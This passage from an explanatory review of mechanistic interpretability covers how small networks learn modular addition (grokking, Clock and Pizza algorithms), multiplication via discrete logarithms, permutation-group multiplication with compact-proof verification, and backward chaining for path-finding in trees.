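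Swaroop looked for this relation in networks that had not yet learned to add and in networks that never did. Swaroop extracted each neuron's dominant frequency and three phases, then built an idealised network by replacing the learned weights with perfectly regular waves of the same frequencies and phases. The results below are averages over 15 runs, with accuracy measured on unseen questions.

| Network | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy when idealised |
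|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, on reaching 99% training accuracy | 0% | 85.2% |
| 30% wrong labels, at the end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1%, which is chance level, so the regular waves do not produce the answers by themselves. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already has.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. Swaroop also built networks from scratch, with random input phases and with output phases set to their sum, and with 256 neurons these reached 98.5% accuracy. Regular waves of equal strength are therefore enough for nearly perfect addition once the phases satisfy that relation. The half-trained networks had learned the phase relation, but the idealisation added the regular waves and equal strengths. When Swaroop kept the strengths and biases the networks had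 learned by the time of memorisation, accuracy fell to between 37% and 63%, depending on the amount of label noise. An important part of the algorithm is in place early, but the original networks do not yet use it to produce their answers.

This also reduces the conflict with the three training phases. Restricted loss depends on how strongly the network's own logits express the key frequencies, whereas Swaroop's method discards strength and keeps phase, so a network can have well-aligned phases and still have a high restricted loss. The two studies also used different kinds of network, so the timing may differ.

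### A race between frequencies

A theory that He and colleagues published in February 2026 explains how phases could align so early. The random starting weights of a neuron contain a little of every frequency. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the strength of its wave in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Their network uses the same weights for both inputs, so the output phase should be twice the input phase. Let D be the angle by which it misses. While all the weights are small,

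dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

where p is the modulus. Meanwhile D moves towards zero. The frequencies do not interact at this stage; each grows at its own pace. Growth is fastest when D is close to zero, and it speeds up as α and β increase, so a small early advantage becomes a large one. If all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights decide the winner.

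Their equations also show that alignment requires little growth. When β has grown to R times its starting value, sin D has shrunk by a factor of R(2R² − 1). A misalignment of 90 degrees falls to about 6 degrees by the time β reaches 1.8 times its starting value. The phases are nearly aligned while the weights are still tiny, and most of the weights' growth comes afterwards.

The proofs assume neurons that square their input, very small starting weights and training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen questions and so no grokking. He and colleagues therefore rely on an experiment to explain grokking, using ReLU neurons, modulus 23 and 75% of the table. During memorisation, several frequencies grew together in each neuron, which gave a distorted version of the final solution that fitted only the training questions and their mirror images (b + a for a + b). Weight decay then removed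 all but one frequency from each neuron while the remaining one kept growing, and the loss on unseen questions fell sharply.

In this account, memory and the algorithm share the same neurons, whereas Varma and colleagues treat them as two separate circuits. Unlike in Nanda and colleagues' results, the total size of the weights was still rising when the loss on unseen questions began to drop, so weight decay can evidently clean up a network's weights without reducing their total size.

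### Features that improve while the loss is flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tracked how the hidden layer changed while the training loss stayed nearly flat. In 20 runs, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on 80% of the addition table for modulus 31. Before the runs began, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout this period, every network got all the training questions right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on unseen questions rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%.

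In that time, the share of the hidden features' variation that depends only on the sum a + b rose from about 2% to nearly 12%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also fitted a new output layer to the hidden features at successive points in training, using only the training questions and without installing the layer in the network. This new layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen questions at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own output layers reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. For over 3,000 updates, the hidden layer therefore contained what was needed to add correctly, but the network still often gave wrong answers.

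Phases can therefore align at memorisation even if the features keep developing long afterwards. In these networks the output layer was the last part to develop, but the order differed in 30 runs with transformers, where a refitted output layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network's own.

The training method was also unusual in that its steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. In a separate set of runs with one hidden layer, 9 of 10 networks met a stricter joint criterion at modulus 23, but only 4 of 10 did at modulus 31 and none did at 47, 61 or 101. With three to five hidden layers, 117 of 120 networks met the same criterion at modulus 31.

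### How many neurons carry the algorithm

The number of neurons involved also changes during the delay. Sager and colleagues estimated it as (Σa)²/Σa², where a is the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. This estimate is 256 if all 256 neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Under ordinary training with the Adam optimiser, the estimate was about 255 when the network first fitted its training questions. It fell to between 151 and 172 by the time accuracy on unseen questions reached 95%, and changed little after that.

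Networks can grok without this shrinking. Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a learning signal of the same size. The finished networks used about 254 neurons instead of 154. They still added with waves at a few frequencies, and their accuracy on unseen questions was 97.6%, compared with 99.8% without the rescaling. When the researchers switched to rescaled gradients after grokking, an existing circuit also spread, covering more than 95% of the layer within 300 epochs, and accuracy stayed above 98%.

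The cause is the balance between learning and weight decay in each neuron. In ordinary training, some neurons receive gradients too weak to offset weight decay, so their outgoing weights shrink until the neurons hardly affect the answer. Reducing the decay separately for each of these neurons, without changing their gradients, spread the circuit just as widely.

Because of this effect, when researchers isolate a circuit by deleting neurons until performance suffers, the circuit's size depends on the learning rule as well as on the algorithm. In networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Sager and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping accuracy at 95%. Between 33 and 98 neurons remained after ordinary training, and between 138 and 229 after training with equalised signals.

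## Different networks, different ways to add

Nanda and colleagues found some version of the Clock algorithm in every network that learned to add with weight decay. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks can also learn a different algorithm for modular addition. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, while Model A had constant attention, which always gives a and b the same weight. Both models learned to add perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but Model A's logits didn't fit the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues named its procedure the Pizza algorithm.

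### The Pizza algorithm

With constant attention, the MLP receives only the average of the two embeddings, and the Pizza algorithm works from there. For a frequency k, with w = 2πk/59, the steps are:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in the Clock algorithm.

2. Take the point halfway between them, which is

   cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

3. Double the angle of this midpoint while keeping its distance from the centre, which gives

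   |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)))

4. Score each candidate c by how well its own direction on the circle matches the result.

The name comes from step 2. On a clock face, 2 + 3 and 10 + 7 both give 5. The midpoint of 2 and 3 is near the edge, in the direction of 2:30, and the midpoint of 10 and 7 is on the opposite side of the centre, towards 8:30. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of a pizza. The network has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

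Step 3 needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is roughly the first coordinate that step 3 requires, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the second. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Absolute values also give the same answer for opposite slices. Trained networks use more neurons than this minimum. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues counted 44 neurons serving a single circle. They checked the doubling by running the MLP on all inputs, and Yip and colleagues later explained it as numerical integration.

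The two algorithms score a candidate differently:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it is the algorithm's weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, and the same is true of 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but the network has the same point for both, so it cannot distinguish them.

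With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Model A relies mainly on the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. With equal weights, the right answer scores as follows:

| Frequency k | Clock, any pair | Pizza, 0 + 0 | Pizza, 0 + 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.530 |
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 0.027 |
| 44 | 1 | 1 | 0.339 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 0.896 |

At frequency 17 the signal for 0 + 26 has almost vanished, and the network depends on the other two frequencies for its answer.

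Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing Model A's embedding to one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and for certain values of a − b it fell to zero, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained just over 99% of the variance in the reduced network's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. When they did the same to Model B, its accuracy did not depend on a − b. This is evidence of the fourth grade, because the explanation predicts where the reduced network goes wrong.

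Model A also had a second circle for each of the three main ones, at twice the frequency, where numbers nearly opposite on the main circle are close together. These extra circles seemed to compensate for the weak pairs, but the finished network was still 99.7% accurate without them.

### What decides between them

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to sort large numbers of networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. If the network only adds the two embeddings, the responses are identical and the measure is 1. In the Clock algorithm, the response to a change in a depends on b, so the two responses generally differ. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B scored 0.33.

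Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 if the logit depends only on the difference. Pizza networks typically score below 0.4 and Clock networks above it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between the two designs. Each head mixed its learned attention pattern, weighted by an attention rate α, with the constant pattern, weighted by 1 − α. In networks of width 128 (where each token is represented by 128 numbers), the Pizza algorithm dominated at low attention rates and the Clock algorithm at high ones, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable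 but does little for attention, which still produces one number for each pair of positions. Consistent with this, they found a network of width 1,024 that used the Pizza algorithm with ordinary attention (α = 1), though it took several tries. Some networks near the transition may use the Clock algorithm on some circles and the Pizza algorithm on others.

These results cover only a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Among one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on unseen questions, 34.3% passed the test for circular embeddings. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. The embeddings of the others formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

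But a network can produce Clock-like outputs without attention. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113. The network reads a, b and the equals sign in turn, updating a single list of 256 numbers each time. It used six frequencies, and the matrix that produces its logits needed only 12 independent directions, two per frequency. At each frequency, the final state matched a combination of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) with an error of at most 1.7%, so any factor that depends on a − b could have only a small effect.

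Removing any one of the six frequencies left this network at least 99.4% accurate. When Rangamani removed them cumulatively, accuracy was still 100% after two, then fell to 87.3%, 28.3%, 6.2% and chance. The network therefore has more frequencies than it needs for high accuracy, and testing each one by removing it alone would make it look unimportant. Rangamani's evidence doesn't show how the recurrent update multiplies the two inputs.

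### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are two versions of one abstract procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The original theorem splits a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller moduli that share no factors. For 91 = 7 × 13, a sum's remainders after division by 7 and 13 together determine its remainder after division by 91. If the two remainders are 3 and 10, the answer must be 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that fits both. Each remainder alone narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17, ..., 87.

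A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split like this, so McCracken and colleagues relax the idea. If a neuron's response is a wave of frequency 11 and the modulus is 66, six steps along the number line take the wave through exactly one full turn. The neuron therefore responds identically to all multiples of 6, which form an exact coset. With a modulus of 67, six steps fall 1/67 of a turn short, so the neuron's response to 6 is almost the same as its response to 0, its response to 12 is slightly less similar, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers that extends a few of these equal steps to either side of a centre an approximate coset.

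A ReLU neuron that receives a wave is active on an approximate coset and outputs zero elsewhere. In the abstract procedure, the network uses a few frequencies, and for each one, a group of neurons with different phases picks out approximate cosets containing the answer. Wrong candidates fall in some of these sets, but only the right answer is near the centre at every frequency, so it gets the highest total. The Clock and Pizza algorithms differ in how the weights produce the waves, which the abstract procedure does not specify.

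The evidence covers MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, and both constant and learnable attention. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves, the networks kept their accuracy over a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* was enough, but later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. With a modulus of 66, networks of every design tended to learn frequencies that divide 66 and so give exact cosets.

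The theory's inequality gives four random frequencies for a modulus of 113, but only eight for 10,000 and twelve for a million. Counts from trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, except in MLPs with a single hidden layer and no embedding. Those learned every available frequency, about half as many as the modulus. Adding either an embedding or another layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

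The unification is also less surprising than it may sound, because any neuron that responds in a wave is active on an approximate coset, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. Most of their evidence therefore shows only that the neurons compute waves. The preference for exact cosets at 66 supports the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem more specifically. The account gives no useful estimate of how many neurons each frequency needs.

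Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the Clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not occur naturally in trained networks. The network with learnable attention in which they found a wave in a plus a wave in b was one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock networks. The inputs to its neurons formed a filled disc of midpoints, as in a Pizza network, rather than the clean circle that the Clock algorithm would produce. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons were very similar whether attention was constant or learnable. Neither of Zhong and colleagues' two measures always separated the two designs when computed on every combination of inputs and candidate answer.

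Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find a different representation in MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. In these networks, the neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the angles of a and b separate and has no weak pairs. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so they regard both as part of one family.

This is good evidence that the Clock and Pizza networks are more alike than their names suggest, but some differences remain. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two designs fairly well, and a few neurons in networks with learnable attention responded to waves in a + b, which constant attention does not supply. Zhong and colleagues' Model B, reduced to one circle, was also equally accurate at every value of a − b, which a pure Pizza network could not be. Most likely, attention does part of the multiplication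 in some networks and the MLP does the rest.

### Multiplication as addition in disguise

Multiplication seemed to require a different algorithm. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to multiply modulo 97. They applied the same Fourier transform that had revealed a few key frequencies in addition, but found all frequencies at similar strength.

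A small modulus shows why Nguyen's relabelling by exponents brings out the pattern. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 run through all the numbers from 1 to 6 before repeating, so each number has an exponent, called its discrete logarithm:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 2 by 6 modulo 7 means adding their logarithms, 2 + 3 = 5, and looking up 3⁵, which is 5. Dividing 12 by 7 also leaves a remainder of 5. The logarithms wrap around at 6 instead of 7, so for 4 × 5 they add up to 9, which becomes 3, and 3³ is 6. Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.

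A cosine that completes one cycle over the logarithms 0 to 5 has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which form a smooth wave. Listed for the numbers 1 to 6, the same values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the wave is hard to recognise. The usual Fourier transform doesn't reveal it either, because of a fact from number theory: with a prime modulus, a cosine and sine of the logarithm together have exactly the same strength at every ordinary frequency except zero, so a perfectly regular embedding has a flat spectrum.

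Nguyen, whose paper appeared in June 2026, also measured the contrast in the modulo-113 transformer. On a scale from 0 (strength spread evenly over all frequencies) to 1 (concentrated in one), the embedding scored 0.07 in the ordinary order and 0.58 in the order of the logarithms. Transformers trained with ten different primes from 59 to 113 all had between four and seven key frequencies in the logarithmic order.

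The main network's frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Logarithms wrap around at 112, and 2, 8 and 56 all divide it, so these three give exact cosets. Only the wave at frequency 47 can distinguish the right answer from its negative (17 from 96, for example), because the logarithms of the two are 56 apart and the other three waves repeat over that distance.

Reordering is an older idea than Nguyen's paper suggests. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov wrote down exact weights for a network that adds, but reported that he could not do so for functions that multiply. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), Doshi, He and colleagues used discrete logarithms to construct those weights, and showed that the weights of a trained MLP also became periodic after reordering. Nguyen cites this work as evidence for the dense spectrum, although it had already found the regular pattern in MLPs.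 A month after *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues reported in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) that they had found the same hidden regularity in MLPs and in kernel machines, which are not neural networks and predict by comparing a new input with their training examples.

Furuta and colleagues took a network trained on addition, froze everything except its embedding and unembedding, and trained those two parts on multiplication. With little training data, this sped up learning, and so did going from multiplication to addition. Freezing the embedding instead made learning harder. These results are consistent with both tasks using the same procedure for combining angles and differing only in how they assign numbers to angles.

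Whether a network appears to have an algorithm can thus depend on the coordinates a researcher uses to inspect it. A flat spectrum, like a failed probe, is weak evidence that a network lacks structure. Reordering the data carries little risk of producing a spurious pattern here, because the mathematics of multiplication fixes the order, and using a different base for the logarithms only renames the frequencies. But researchers had to understand the task to choose that order, and nobody has the equivalent knowledge for most of what large networks do.

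## Multiplying permutations: two explanations of the same networks

In 2023 and 2024, two teams analysed the same kind of small network, trained to combine permutations, and described different algorithms, even though the mathematics of the task is well understood. A third team then tried to turn the explanations into proofs about the networks' accuracy.

### Permutations, cosets and matrices

A permutation of three objects rearranges them among three places. There are six such permutations, and performing two in succession always gives one of the six. The product ab means "first b, then a". The order matters. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2 and then those in places 2 and 3 moves the object that started in place 1 to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order moves it to place 2.

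A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give another member. The bracketing of a longer chain doesn't affect the result, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member a has an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 are also a group, called cyclic because adding 1 repeatedly runs through all of them.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. For example, two of the six permutations leave the object in place 3 where it is, and these two form a subgroup. Applying the same further permutation after each of them gives a coset, whose members all send that object to the same place. The six permutations fall into three such cosets, one for each destination. Applying the further permutation first gives a different kind of coset, whose members all put the same object in place 3.

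A representation ρ assigns each member of a group a matrix so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). If the three objects are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For these matrices, it is 2 for the identity, 0 for the three swaps and −1 for the two rotations. Another representation, the sign, assigns each permutation a single number, which is 1 if the permutation is made of an even number of swaps and −1 if it is made of an odd number. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones.

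The disputed networks multiply permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so the full multiplication table has 14,400 entries. The counterpart of the triangle is a four-dimensional figure with five corners, all the same distance apart. The 4 × 4 matrices that permute its corners form the standard representation. The trace of each matrix is the number of objects its permutation leaves in place, minus one, so it is 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other permutation.

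### The first explanation: multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks work with these matrices. Their main network had separate embeddings for a and b, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and an output layer. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the embeddings.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer to get ρ(ab).
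3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹).

If c = ab, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. With the standard representation, the right answer scores 4 and the closest wrong answers score 2. For cyclic groups, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

In the main network, the traces for the sign and standard representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 standard matrices. Seven neurons handled only the sign, 119 handled only the standard representation, and two were always off. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of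 uniform guessing. Removing the parts that matched a or b alone did not change the loss.

The evidence is weakest for step 2. The product ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the standard neurons, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounted for 76.7%. Chughtai and colleagues described how ReLUs could multiply single numbers, but not how they could multiply larger matrices.

They had chosen this task to test whether similar training always produces the same circuits. Networks trained on seven different groups all appeared to use the algorithm, but with different representations. Over 50 runs on permutations of five objects, differing only in their random seed, the most common outcome was a network that learned the sign and the standard representation. Other networks learned additional or different representations, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Matrix size did not explain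 the pattern. The standard representation appeared much more often than a variant formed by multiplying each of its matrices by the sign, although the variant's matrices are the same size and would perform better for the same total weight.

### The second explanation: eliminating cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained 128 networks with the same design on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b. Stander and colleagues noticed that these numbers took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

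In their example, such a neuron detects whether ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If b moves that object to place k, and a moves the object in place j to place 1, the neuron receives 2k − 6 from b and 6 − 2j from a, which add up to 2(k − j). This sum is zero exactly when k = j, which is when ab moves the object from place 5 to place 1.

A ReLU outputs zero for negative totals, so a second neuron with reversed signs covers those cases. If either neuron is active, ab does not make this move, and the output weights raise the score of every candidate that doesn't make it either. The network has such neurons for all 25 combinations of starting place and destination, so in effect it rules out cosets until only one permutation is left. The right answer gets every increase, while a wrong candidate misses at least one because it sends at least one object to the wrong place.

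To measure how closely a neuron follows the cosets of a subgroup H, Stander and colleagues took the function f that gives the neuron's input from a (or from b) and calculated

C_H(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f over the whole group)

This score is zero if f is constant on every coset. One neuron's score fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to below 10⁻⁵ after 130,000. Using the best-fitting subgroup for each neuron, over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most of those scored below 10⁻⁶. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

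Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices, apart from the single numbers that represent a permutation's sign. They argue that the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share. For the standard representation, both explanations give the same scores, because the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹) is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. The match between logits and traces therefore does not show which explanation is correct.

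### Causal tests that a third algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset explanation's predictions by altering their networks. For example, reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons should not harm performance, but reversing only one should severely harm it because the two would no longer cancel. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance, since one neuron could then do what previously took two. The results matched these predictions.

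Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the identity alone, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm. Their accuracy nevertheless changed in the same directions:

| Change to the network | Permutations of five | Addition modulo 53 |
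|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLUs with absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The tests could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them is only weak evidence for it.

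### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues instead used a method called compact proofs. They wrote a program, the verifier, that takes a network's weights and an explanation of them and works out an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer to every wrong one.
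3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the questions for which the margin is larger than this limit.

The real network must answer those questions correctly, so their share of all questions is a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only makes the limit in step 3 larger, which lowers the bound.

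The proof has to be faster than running the network on every input, as with the bounds that Yip and colleagues derived for modular addition. For m neurons and n group elements, running every input takes time proportional to mn³, while the verifiers take time proportional to mn².

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%, and at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing this bound took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking everything. They did not build a verifier for the explanation by Chughtai and colleagues, which does not specify how the ReLUs multiply matrices.

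The coset explanation also doesn't specify which input values a network should use, though many different sets would cancel in the right cases. It specifies little about the output weights except which ones should be smaller. The verifier has to assume the worst case for anything unspecified, and the resulting limit on the error was larger than the margin.

This makes a proved bound a stricter test than an ablation. When researchers remove the parts they consider irrelevant, the remaining parts still have their trained weights, which may do useful things that the explanation doesn't cover. In a proof, every difference between the real weights and the idealised ones counts against the explanation. The explanation must also be simpler than the network, or it saves no time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

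A low bound is much weaker evidence than a high one, because a weak proof can also produce a low bound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

### An explanation that combines the two

Wu and colleagues' explanation uses both matrices and cosets. It starts from the five corners that the standard matrices permute. For each pair of corners p and q, the network has a neuron, or several that act as one, with the output

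ReLU[p·ρ(a)v − v·ρ(b)q]

Here v is a direction that all these neurons share. The neuron contributes to the logit of c with the weight −p·ρ(c)q. Since ρ(a) and ρ(b) only rearrange the corners, the sum over all pairs is the same as

−Σ p·ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)q × ReLU[v·(p − q)]

When c = ab, the middle matrix is the identity, which leaves p·q. This is positive only if p and q are the same corner, and then the ReLU is zero, so the right answer gets no penalty. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some corners onto others, which can produce penalties. Wu and colleagues prove that, with the standard representation, the right answer has the highest score for any v.

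The formula accounts for both earlier findings. Each neuron's input from a is a combination of the entries of ρ(a), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. This input is also constant on cosets, because every permutation that leaves one particular object in place also leaves the corner p in place. Neither team had described how the neurons fit together. There is one for every pair of corners, and they all share the same v. This arrangement makes the score depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the idealised margin is the same for every question and the verifier needs to calculate it only once.

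The number of pairs may also explain which representations networks learn. The standard representation permutes five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The variant with the sign needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which never appeared in the 50 runs, needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons, more than the 128 in the main network. Wu and colleagues report that ranking the representations by number of vectors gives the same order as ranking them by how often Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned them.

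However, the explanation covers only about half of the networks. In 45 of the 100, v differed between neurons or some pairs of corners were missing. Among the other 55, the average bound was 91.7%. The explanation failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and for 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. Wu and colleagues discovered this gap when their proofs failed. Checking for the properties that the two earlier teams had described would not have been enough to reveal it, because all the networks had them.

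Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper proposes deriving the proofs from a crosscoder, a model trained to break down the activations of several layers into one shared set of features.

### How training selects representations

Later work supports part of the combined explanation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends their theory of modular addition to all finite groups, again for networks with squaring neurons trained on the complete table. Using an approximation that holds while the outputs are small, they prove that each neuron converges to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has a separate one). The matrix that describes the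 neuron's output weights becomes proportional to the product of the two that describe its input weights, a relation Wu and colleagues had observed in trained ReLU networks. The proof that the neurons together give the right answers covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and the evidence for other groups is experimental.

In those experiments, neurons settled more often on representations with larger matrices, because random starting weights contain more of them. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) found a preference for smaller matrices. They prove that networks with tiny starting weights learn representations one at a time. If each group member has its own label and the network combines k of them, the priority of a representation with real d × d matrices is proportional to d^(−(k−1)/2). The sign therefore has only twice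 the priority of the standard representation when the network combines two permutations, but 16 times the priority when it combines five. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that Chughtai and colleagues found no fixed order because the effect is so small for two permutations.

Both results can be true, since one concerns how many neurons end up using each representation and the other concerns the order in which a network learns them. Neither analysis covers the kind of network in the original dispute, a ReLU network trained with weight decay on part of the multiplication table. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still find out which representations a network uses only after training it.

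## Finding paths in trees, graphs and mazes

Unlike adding two numbers, finding a path can take few steps or many, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to compute them before it outputs its next token. Researchers have studied how networks handle this limit on small artificial puzzles, because a program can generate any number of them and check every answer exactly.

The puzzles are graphs, which consist of nodes (also called vertices) and edges that connect pairs of nodes. A tree is a graph with a root node, in which every other node has exactly one parent.

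### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a network on trees with 16 nodes, where each node has at most two children. The input lists the edges in random order, each as a parent followed by its child, and then gives the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root. The network must write the path from root to goal, one node at a time. The network has six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

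At the root, nothing shows which child leads to the goal. Going up from the goal involves no such choice, since every node has only one parent. The network takes this easier route, which Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining:

1. Layer 1 gathers the edges. Its head copies each edge's parent to the position of the child, so that a single position holds both ends of the edge. It also copies the goal to the last position in the row, where the network produces its answer.
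2. Each later layer climbs one level. At the last position, its head finds the edge whose child is the highest node reached so far, and copies that edge's parent to the last position.

A network with L layers can therefore climb L − 1 edges (five for this network), because the first layer gathers the edges instead of climbing one.

Take a tree with five nodes and the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4 and 4→5, where the root is 1 and the goal is 5:

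| Layer | What the head does | Chain at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores each parent with its child and copies the goal | 5 |
| 2 | Finds the edge 4→5 | 4→5 |
| 3 | Finds the edge 3→4 | 3→4→5 |
| 4 | Finds the edge 1→3 | 1→3→4→5 |
| 5 and 6 | Stop climbing | 1→3→4→5 |

The chain has reached node 1, the start of the path, so the network outputs the next node, 3. With 3 added to the input, the network climbs from the goal again to get 4, and then 5.

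Probes support the first step. After layer 1, a probe could read the whole edge at the child's position with a perfect F1 score of 1.00, up from 0.11 before that layer. At the parent's position, the score was only 0.19. This fits the account, because the parent comes first and each position in this network can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

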